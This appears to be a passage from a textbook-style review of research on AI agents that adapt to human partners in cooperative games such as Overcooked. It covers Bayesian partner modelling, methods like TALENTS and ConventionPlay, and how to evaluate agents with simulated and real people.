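Take again the game in which an agent and a person both choose routine A or B and earn 10 points whenever they match. This time, type A people prefer routine A and type B people prefer routine B, but everyone follows their own routine only 80% of the time. The agent knows that 60% of people are type A, so its belief in type A starts at 0.6. If the person uses routine B, Bayes' rule lowers that belief to

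(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

A second B lowers it to 0.09. The chance that the person will use B again is then about 75%, so the agent can expect 7.5 points from playing B.

This calculation assumes that people never change type. If they switch with probability 0.1 between rounds, the agent has to move its belief back towards the middle before it chooses again:

0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.17

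Playing B is now worth only about 7 points. If the agent could earn a safe 7.2 by working alone, it should do that, whereas an agent that ignored switching would rely on the person. (An agent that also made the correction after the first round would reach 0.18 instead of 0.17.)

The agent recognises a partner's type more slowly when people follow their routines less reliably. If people follow their routine 80% of the time, each B multiplies the odds in favour of type B by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If they follow it only 60% of the time, each B multiplies the odds by 1.5, and more of their actions suggest the wrong type. To lower its belief in type A to 0.09 with a type B partner who never switches, the agent needs an average of 3.3 rounds at 80% and 35 rounds at 60%.

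Switching also makes old evidence less reliable. If an agent assumes fixed types, a long run of As takes an equally long run of Bs to cancel out, as with the person who switched from plates to onions. An agent that allows for a 10% chance of switching is never more than about 87% sure of type A before a choice, so two Bs in a row are enough to make it favour type B. However, a steady type A person will slip twice in a row in 4% of pairs of rounds, and the agent will then wrongly treat them as type B. The best balance between ignoring slips and responding quickly to real switches depends on how often each happens, which varies from person to person.

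### TALENTS: types learned from play

Real partners aren't labelled A or B, so an agent also has to learn what the types are. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an agent called TALENTS that learns the types from recorded games. A longer paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), reports the same number of participants and identical test statistics, so the two appear to describe one study. The study used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery.

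The method has five steps:

1. Train a population of artificial agents and record hundreds of games between them. For the human study, the researchers used 24 agents with different preferences, created by adding rewards or penalties for jobs such as washing plates or taking mushrooms.
2. Fit an encoder and a decoder, much as GAMMA does. The encoder condenses 50 time steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and the decoder uses these to predict the player's next 50 actions.
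3. Sort these rows of numbers into clusters, each of which stands for a type of strategy. In one kitchen, the best grouping had 11 clusters.
4. Train the cooperating agent. In each game, the decoder plays the partner in a style drawn from one cluster, and the agent receives that cluster's label. For each label, the agent learns which of its own actions to make more or less likely.
5. With a new partner, have every cluster predict the partner's next action, give more weight to the clusters that predict well, and play the response to the cluster with the most weight.

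The last step uses an algorithm called fixed share. After each action, it multiplies a cluster's weight by

(the probability the cluster gave to that action)^η

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then mixes them with equal weights for all K clusters:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight + α / K

With two clusters, η = 1 and α = 0.2, this is the same calculation as the one for people who switch between types A and B. TALENTS uses η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. With this η, an action four times as likely under one cluster as under another changes their relative weights by a factor of only 1.3. The large α makes older actions lose their influence quickly.

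Fixed share is one of a family of methods that minimise regret, the extra error an agent makes compared with the best choice in hindsight. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the single best cluster for the whole game, while tracking regret compares it with the best sequence of clusters that has a limited number of changes. If there are few changes and α suits their number, the average tracking regret per step shrinks as the game gets longer.

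*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* argues that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest familiar strategy. This claim is too strong because it rests on the error in predicting the partner's actions, not on the team's score. A cluster could predict most of a cook's moves correctly but miss the one that determines which recipe she is making.

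### A change of partner, and a test with people

Li and colleagues tested whether TALENTS could adapt to change by replacing its artificial partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. They compared it with a version that left out the mixing step (equivalent to setting α to 0). This version kept its belief about the first partner and earned less in the second half. The result supports discounting old evidence, although replacing a partner is a more abrupt change than practice or a shift in mood usually causes.

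With unfamiliar artificial partners, TALENTS averaged 606 points across the kitchens, compared with 374 for GAMMA and 344 for an ordinary best response to the population. E3T, which predicts its partner's next move but doesn't sort partners into types, scored 549. An agent may therefore get much of the benefit without identifying types. TALENTS scored lower than the ordinary best response in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. The researchers suggest that many of its training partners were so ineffective there that it earned few rewards to learn from.

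For the human study, Li and colleagues collected data from 119 people, who each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. They played one game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with the ordinary best response. The researchers dropped inactive players from the scores and people who failed attention checks from the ratings. They don't state how many remained, but the degrees of freedom in their tests imply about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

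Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p < 0.05). People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust, but the only significant differences reported were with the ordinary best response, not with GAMMA. The study didn't test a version of TALENTS without the mixing step, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting during play and how much from training with separate types of partner.

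### Choosing a way of playing before choosing a move

A cook who carries an onion round the kitchen makes dozens of small moves as part of one plan. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, built an agent that likewise separates plans from individual moves. At the higher level, a manager with memory observes the game and picks one of five or six "skills", each a way of playing. A lower-level policy then chooses moves in that style until the agent decides to end the skill.

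If both levels train only on the team's score, the skills tend to merge into one dominant way of playing. Ahmad and colleagues prevent this by paying the lower level a bonus of

KL(actions under this skill, average actions over all skills)

The bonus is zero if every skill leads to the same moves, and it grows as the skills diverge. It depends only on the agent's own actions, so it makes the skills different but not necessarily useful. The manager still has to learn from the team's score which skill suits which partner.

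The researchers recruited 30 people to play with this agent and with HiPT, an earlier two-level method, in separate sessions. The 24 people who completed both averaged higher scores with the new agent in all five classic layouts. They averaged 60 with the new agent and 46 with HiPT in Coordination Ring, and 35 and 20 in Forced Coordination. The improvements range from 30% to 75% in the paper's results table, but the text gives 22% to 47%. The human study didn't include a one-level agent, so it doesn't show whether two levels work better with people than one.

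### A partner who is out of sight

In most Overcooked experiments, the agent can always see its partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, limited each player's view to the 7 by 7 squares centred on that player. When the partner leaves this area, the agent has to infer where the partner has gone as well as what they are likely to do.

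The agent's belief about its partner's location starts from where it last saw them. After three steps, the partner can be at most three steps away, so the range of possible squares grows with time. The belief about behaviour has two parts, one for the partner's next few actions and one for their more persistent habits. During training, the agent learns these beliefs from recordings of what its partners did, but during play it uses only its own view.

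Adding both beliefs raised the average score with artificial partners in one kitchen from 182 to 249. Yang and colleagues also tested the finished agent when it couldn't use its beliefs to choose actions. The score dropped most with partners that spent the most time out of sight, as we would expect if the beliefs make up for missing information.

Sixty-six people then played with this agent, with GAMMA, and with GOAT, a method that generates deliberately difficult training partners. They scored highest with the new agent and most often ranked it easiest to cooperate with. This is good evidence for the complete agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of its beliefs, because the agent had also trained with a better model of partners, which had learned from both players' views of the recorded games.

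### What a person can do in the next task

Knowing which way a partner walks round one kitchen may not help an agent in another. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, instead estimate what the partner can do, which is more likely to carry over to a new task. They describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as handling plates, chopping vegetables and delivering dishes.

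After each task, their method draws 500 possible lists and works out how the team would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists for which the result is close to what happened. If the partner can chop in 80% of the lists it keeps, the agent's belief that they can chop is 0.8. The agent uses these beliefs to divide the work in the next task.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. In Overcooked, the agent also learned a good deal about its artificial partners and gave them fewer jobs they couldn't do. But two of the three types of partner still had to correct the agent about as often as before. Several plans can be equally good, and an agent that knows a cook can fetch both tomatoes and plates still doesn't know which she will fetch.

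Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 225 games in which 15 people played with an assistant whose policy was fixed. They restricted what each person could do, so they knew the correct answers. They analysed the recordings afterwards, so nobody played with an agent that was adapting to them.

The original method did badly because people often did the task differently from the single plan it predicted. The researchers therefore extended it to compare each game with up to 50 different plans. For the three sets of restrictions, the share of abilities it got wrong fell from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39, and from 0.46 to 0.27. These results are still poor, because the first and third sets each removed three of the ten abilities, and an agent that assumed people could do everything would have got 0.30 wrong on those sets.

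### When the person adapts too

So far, the agent has been trying to identify a partner whose behaviour it doesn't affect. In practice, people also respond to what the agent does. In co-adaptation, a person and an agent each change in response to the other.

A rule that works well with a steady partner, such as copying the partner's last routine, can fail when the partner is also adapting. If the agent starts with routine A, the person starts with routine B, and each copies the other, they will swap routines every round and never match. If each copies at random only half the time, they will match after two rounds on average, because exactly one of them changes in half of the rounds. They would match in the next round if one kept the same routine while the other copied, but they will never match if both always keep their routines.

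A person's actions are also harder to interpret when she adapts to the agent. If she uses routine B because the agent has just used it, her choice is weak evidence that she prefers B. An agent that updates its beliefs as if she had chosen independently may mistake an effect of its own behaviour for her habit.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, proved that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated matrix game. In such a game, two players repeatedly make the same kind of choice, and a table gives the payoff for each combination of choices. The result holds even if the partner is guaranteed to cooperate with an agent that plays some fixed strategy.

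For example, in the game with routines A and B, suppose one partner uses A forever if the agent opens with A, but otherwise chooses at random forever. Another partner does the same with B. An agent that always plays A earns 10 points in every later round with the first partner, and one that always plays B does equally well with the second. But an agent that doesn't know which partner it has must make its opening choice before it can learn anything. If it guesses wrong, it can never average more than 5 points a round, whatever it learns afterwards.

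Most people are more patient than these partners, who never forgive a mistake. But a person who loses patience after a few early failures still poses a milder version of the same problem, because the agent's attempts to learn about her make her harder to work with. The theorem does not rule out learning to cooperate with people, but it means that a designer has to make some assumption about how they adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss one such assumption, that partners adapt only rationally.

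### Probing before following

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes the narrower assumption that a partner may know several of a task's conventions but not all of them. It compares the agent to a new chef in a professional kitchen, who can fit in with the way the team already works or propose a better way, hoping that the other cooks can switch to it.

According to Sriraman and colleagues, an agent trained by fictitious co-play or a similar method learns only to follow its partner, because none of its training partners could change to a better convention. ConventionPlay adds partners that can change. The researchers first train agents by self-play and group them into conventions based on which agents score well together. They then train adaptive partners, each of which learns to follow a random selection of these conventions. The final agent trains with both the fixed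 and the adaptive partners.

The table gives average scores in three games where some conventions are worth more than others. The researchers rescaled the scores, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action for 20 rounds | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 24.0 |
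| Meeting at one of six landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object with shared tools | 44.7 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The largest relative gain was in the tool game, where two adaptive players can each wait for the other to commit and get nothing done. ConventionPlay avoids this by making the first move. It tries a better convention and gives way if the partner doesn't follow.

Trying alternatives takes time. When a fixed partner used the least valuable action in the 20-round game, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at no more than 5%. But in a version of the tool game where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74 and the best rival scored 81, about 9% more.

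All the test partners were artificial. The adaptive partners in the table came from the same procedure as those used in training, although ConventionPlay also did better with adaptive partners that the researchers had programmed by hand. A person may need more than six rounds to notice that the agent is suggesting something. An agent that seems to ignore her routine may also annoy her.

### Steering the team

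Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward an agent in training for moving the whole team towards patterns of play that have worked well. They argue that training with a very wide range of partners can produce an agent that copes with everyone but is poor at sustaining good teamwork. The problem grows with the size of the team. In one simulated kitchen, three agents trained with a standard method struggled to discover even a simple assembly line.

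Their method first trains several teams of artificial agents. Each agent earns a bonus when its action makes it more likely that a teammate will soon take an important next step, for instance when it puts an onion within the teammate's reach. A second bonus, based on MEP, keeps the teams different from one another. The researchers then train a network to estimate which of these teams the current play most resembles. They rate the current play as

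Q = the sum over teams of (probability that play resembles the team) × (the team's quality, from 0 to 1)

Suppose one team has a quality of 0.9 and another 0.4, and play resembles the better team's with probability 0.3. Q is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the probability rises to 0.7 a few steps later, Q rises to 0.75, and the agent earns a steering bonus proportional to the 0.20 increase, in addition to the ordinary reward for serving soup.

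The bonus counts only increases, because Sheng and Paleja did not want to punish every brief lapse. A team that gets worse and then recovers could earn the bonus twice. The ordinary reward discourages this only if the team loses enough soup during the lapses.

In tests with simulated partners, Sheng and Paleja report that their method led to better team performance than competing methods, in teams of two and three. They report the same result from a study with 30 people, in which each team of two people and one agent shared a kitchen. This is a harder test than the usual pair of one person and one agent, because the agent has to fit in with whatever the two people have already worked out. By taking a clear lead, the agent could help the team avoid repeated collisions or everyone waiting for someone else to start.

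People may have to do most of the adjusting. The agent learns to favour patterns from teams of artificial agents, and the steering bonus depends only on how well those teams scored. It doesn't account for how much a person has to change, or whether they would rather work another way. A higher score could mean that the agent helped two people find a sensible division of work, or that they gave up their own plan because the agent didn't adapt to it.

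People readily make allowances for an agent, as they did when they learned to step aside for Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents. Steering a person is therefore easier to justify if the agent gives way after a failed attempt, as ConventionPlay does, because someone who can't or doesn't want to change can then keep their own routine.

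## How can we tell whether an agent works with people in general?

Researchers can test a cooperating agent by pairing it with agents from other training runs (cross-play), artificial partners kept out of training, human proxies, or real people. Only tests with real people directly measure cooperation with people, but they are also the slowest and most expensive.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
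|---|---|---|
| Cross-play | The agent doesn't rely on conventions from its own training run | Habits that all the runs share but people don't |
| Held-out artificial partners | The agent can handle the kinds of behaviour that the designer thought of | Behaviour that nobody thought to program |
| Human proxies | The agent can work with the usual behaviour in the recorded games | Rare players, practice, moods, and reactions to a machine |
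| Real people | The agent worked with these participants, on this task, on that day | Other kinds of people, and the same people later |

Tests with artificial partners, such as cross-play, don't always rank agents in the same order as tests with people. Across the six training methods that Kang and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between average scores in cross-play and average scores with people was only about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order. Six methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but enough to show that a high cross-play score can't replace a test with people.

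Held-out partners are easier to control than people, because the designer knows exactly how they behave and can change one thing at a time. For example, an agent could play with the same scripted cook at 60%, 80% and 100% consistency, whereas a researcher couldn't ask a person to be inconsistent by a set amount.

### Language models in the role of customers

Language models can serve as a new kind of human proxy. The designer gives a model a description of a person and their goals, and the model plays that person. Many tests of customer-service agents already work this way. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent has to look up the booking or order, follow the company's rules and make the right changes. A program then checks the company's database for those changes.

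In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customer instead. They recruited 451 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in those tasks.

To compare the models with people, they calculated an index from 0 to 100 by averaging six parts. Four parts concern behaviour. If a simulator does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, its score for that behaviour is

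100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares how simulators and people rated the same conversations. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, and for the groups of people compared with one another.

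| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification and expressing doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions when something goes wrong | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

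Style accounts for more than two fifths of the gap. The simulators were too wordy, too polite and too alike. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they often suggested another approach, whereas a person might have complained.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people, it succeeded less often than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions, since these models behaved even less like real customers.

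The general-purpose models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.1, so newer ones may do better. However, more capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem either. A prompt that the researchers wrote for GPT-5-mini based on their findings made some behaviours more human, but the model's index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

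Even a perfect score would not show that a simulator covers the range of human behaviour, because the index's behavioural parts compare averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15.3% of messages, the simulator would score 100 for politeness, although some real customers are always polite and others never are. The study also can't show how consistent each person is, because most of the 451 participants must have had only one of the 495 conversations (three for each of 165 tasks).

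### Different simulators and different people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, showed that a test result can depend heavily on the simulator. They kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A designer who changed simulators between two tests could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

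The researchers then chose 18 tasks, evenly spread from easy to hard, and asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do four each. The American participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with the speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

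Among people aged 55 or over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of the older participants spoke African American Vernacular English. Because race and dialect went together in the sample, the study can't show whether the agent had trouble with the dialect itself. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The simulated customers were also less accurate stand-ins for some groups than for others. Averaged across difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with them was off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

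Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer, yet the agent succeeded in 30.8% of those tasks with the American participants. An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task would fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. This can't explain the difference in success between the two groups, because both drew their tasks from the same 18.

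### What a fixed profile leaves out

A designer could try to represent different groups by giving each simulated person a profile with an age, a background and a personality. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that a fixed profile can't capture how one person's behaviour changes from situation to situation.

Their data come from an earlier study, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which collected three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community. Software scored each post on 26 measures of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. According to the study, 72–74% of the variance was within people and the rest was between them.

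The between-person share is almost certainly much too high. Suppose the users did not differ at all, and single posts had a variance of 1. The average of three posts would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1/3. Treating that as a difference between people gives

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

which is almost the reported figure. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that 26% is probably an upper bound. Harry and Feng correct for this error and put the between-person share at about 1% for the Big Five traits.

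Much of the other 99% may be measurement error, so this result doesn't mean that people have almost no stable personality. Harry and colleagues scored each post with two methods, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. They attribute this to differences in calibration, but a difference in scale or average level would not lower a correlation. The methods agreed better on the overall pattern of a post's 26 scores (0.71), though part of that agreement may arise because some of the 26 scores are higher than others for every post. The experience-sampling studies, which found between-person shares of roughly 16% to 33%, are probably a better guide to how much people differ.

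Harry and Feng's main argument concerns the interaction between person and situation:

interaction = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

Suppose cook A delivers five soups in a wide kitchen and one in a narrow kitchen, while cook B delivers three in each. Both cooks average 3, the kitchens average 4 and 2, and the overall average is 3. Cook A's interaction in the wide kitchen is 5 − 3 − 4 + 3 = 1, so cook A delivers one more soup there than we would expect from the averages for the cook and the kitchen. Some of this interaction may be typical of a group, for instance if all nervous cooks slow down in narrow kitchens. Harry and Feng are interested in the rest, which is specific to the individual.

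A simulator with a fixed profile bases its behaviour on the profile, the situation and chance. Harry and Feng assume that, once a person's general type and demographics are known, the profile and the situation carry no further information about how that individual reacts. Under this assumption, they prove that the simulated reactions can't correlate with the part of the real reactions that is specific to the individual, however detailed the profile or capable the model.

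The assumption does most of the work in this proof. A profile could record that someone talks freely with friends but hardly speaks in meetings, and Harry and Feng accept that a profile built from a person's own responses in several situations would break the assumption. They also prove that a small amount of such information allows only a limited match:

covariance ≤ 4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

Here M is the largest possible reaction, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much the profile and the situation reveal about the individual's reactions. The covariance can never exceed M² anyway, and the limit given by the formula already reaches M² when ε₁ + ε₂ is 0.125, or about 0.18 bits. That is less than a fifth of the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The limit is therefore of little use for a profile based on, say, a long interview.

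Harry and Feng propose a simulator that first chooses an "identity state", such as parent or employee, to suit the situation and then acts accordingly. They tested this design and two fixed-profile designs on the Reddit data, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce the behaviour. The table gives averages over the Big Five traits.

| Source of behaviour | Variance between people | Correlation with real individual reactions |
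|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1% | – |
| Profile only | 91% | 0.026 |
| Profile and name of the community | 80% | 0.025 |
| Identity state chosen for the community | 29% | 0.004 |

The 91% is not surprising, since a simulator that has no information about which community it is in has little basis for changing its behaviour. The 29% overstates how well the new design did, because the estimates for single traits ranged from −25% to 59% and only extraversion came close to the real value. None of the designs clearly reproduced individual reactions, although the measurements were so noisy that the test could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.04. The new design also works from stored facts about the person, so it too would need information about how that person behaves in different situations.

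Simulated people can also be very sensitive to wording. Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, in which the effect of an advertisement for a clinical trial depended on how much people trusted the healthcare system. Given only the respondents' profiles, the simulator got the direction of five of the six effects right. When the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme, it got all six directions wrong.

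### Realistic variation without realistic causes

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, found that giving simulated people fixed profiles does not necessarily make them too consistent from day to day. They created 300 imaginary employees with fixed identities and wrote a story about each employee for each of six working days. Each of 36 language models then rated how engaged, safe, creative and trusting the employees felt each day. Of the 34 models that produced complete data, 26 matched published research in how much of the variance was between people and how much was within each person.

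The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Vaid and Whillans supplied a detailed account of every day, whereas Harry and Feng's fixed profiles included at most a community's name. Harry and Feng's proof concerns individual reactions and doesn't rule out a realistic amount of variation. Vaid and Whillans based their employees' starting values on published norms, which may have made a realistic balance easier to reach.

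However, the employees' feelings were only weakly related to the day's events. The correlations were about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in research with people. Squaring these correlations shows that events accounted for about 0.25% of the daily variation in feelings, against 4% to 49% in people. The models usually got the direction of an effect right but made it far too weak.

When simulated people are used to test an agent that adapts, the way they vary matters. If they are too steady, the test will favour an agent that judges its partner early and never revises that judgement. If they vary for no apparent reason, an agent gains nothing by noticing that its partner slows down after a collision or gives up after several failures. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking how well models match people across individuals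 and conditions as well as on average. For simulated people, that should include checking how the same person responds to different events.

### A good score is not enough

Tests with people have mostly compared scores, but people may not want to work with the agent that scores highest. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three experiments on this, with 501 people in total. Participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. In the original version, a player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

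The researchers trained agents to pursue either their own reward alone or a balance between both players' rewards. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each of the four agents. They rated the agents trained on both players' rewards as warmer, and the agents without random moves as more competent.

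People preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones. Between the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it took fewer of their coins. People therefore welcome competence in a partner only if the partner uses it for shared goals.

A second experiment, with 99 people, repeated the comparison with rewards that were never negative. In the third, 301 people each played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did. The choice is a stronger test than a questionnaire because it determines whether people play the next round with the agent.

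Players' interests partly conflict in Coins, so the results may not carry over fully to games with a shared score. But preferences and scores have also diverged in Overcooked. In Jha and colleagues' study, people scored higher with E3T but preferred the agent that had trained in many kitchens and got in their way less.

An automatic score can also be wrong about whether an agent has helped. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people thought that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark, and some from customers not noticing errors in the database. Researchers therefore need to report the score and people's judgements separately.

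### A study that can separate style from a bad day

In most experiments with cooperating agents, such as Zhang and colleagues' study with 73 people, each person plays one short game with each agent. That is enough to compare the agents' average scores. But if someone did badly with one agent, we can't tell whether her usual style didn't suit that agent, she was tired that day, or she was unlucky.

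Suppose researchers compare agents A and B by subtracting each person's score with B from their score with A. This difference varies from person to person. Say that its variance consists of 4 for how well the agents suit that person's stable style, 4 for the day and 16 for chance in single games. If each person plays g games with each agent in each of r sessions on different days, the variance of their average difference is

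4 + 4/r + 16/(r × g)

Only the first 4 reflects stable style. Dividing it by the total gives the reliability, which is the share of the observed variance that would remain if the study went on forever.

| Design | Games with each agent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One session, one game with each agent | 1 | 0.17 |
| One session, 12 games with each agent | 12 | 0.43 |
| Four sessions, three games with each agent | 12 | 0.63 |

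The last two designs need the same amount of play, but spreading it over four days makes the measurement of each person much more reliable. However many games people play on one day, the reliability can't exceed 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. Twelve sessions with one game each would raise reliability to 0.71, but researchers couldn't tell the effect of the day from chance in a single game.

Researchers should report both the average result and the results for the worst-served people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, for example, the overall success rate among American participants was 45.2%, but the rate among older speakers of African American Vernacular English was 33.4%. Researchers should therefore recruit enough people from each group they want to describe, including beginners and older people.

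Finding the worst-served individuals is harder, because the people who do worst in a single game mostly had bad luck. With the variances above and bell-shaped distributions, the tenth of people with the lowest differences after one game would appear to be 8.6 points below average. Over many more games, the same people would average only about 1.4 points below. Researchers can avoid this error by using half of each person's sessions to identify the worst-served people and the other half to measure how they do. They also need a large sample, since a tenth of 40 people is only four.

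Each person should play with several agents, so that researchers can distinguish people who score poorly with every agent from people who have trouble with only one. The order of the agents should be random, because people improve with practice and may carry habits from one agent to the next. A separate group could keep the same agent throughout, to show how person and agent adapt to each other.

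Researchers could let participants choose at the end of each session whether to keep the agent, as in the Coins experiment. They should also report who drops out and which games they exclude, because the people who leave may be those the agent served worst. When Carroll and colleagues included the uncooperative games, their agent's advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant.

Such a study is feasible, since Schurr and colleagues had 90 adults do online tasks every week for 12 weeks. But it costs too much to repeat for every new agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Tests without people should rule out only agents that clearly fail. If Kang and colleagues had used cross-play to choose three of the six methods for their study with people, they would have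 dropped E3T and MEP, which came second and third with people.
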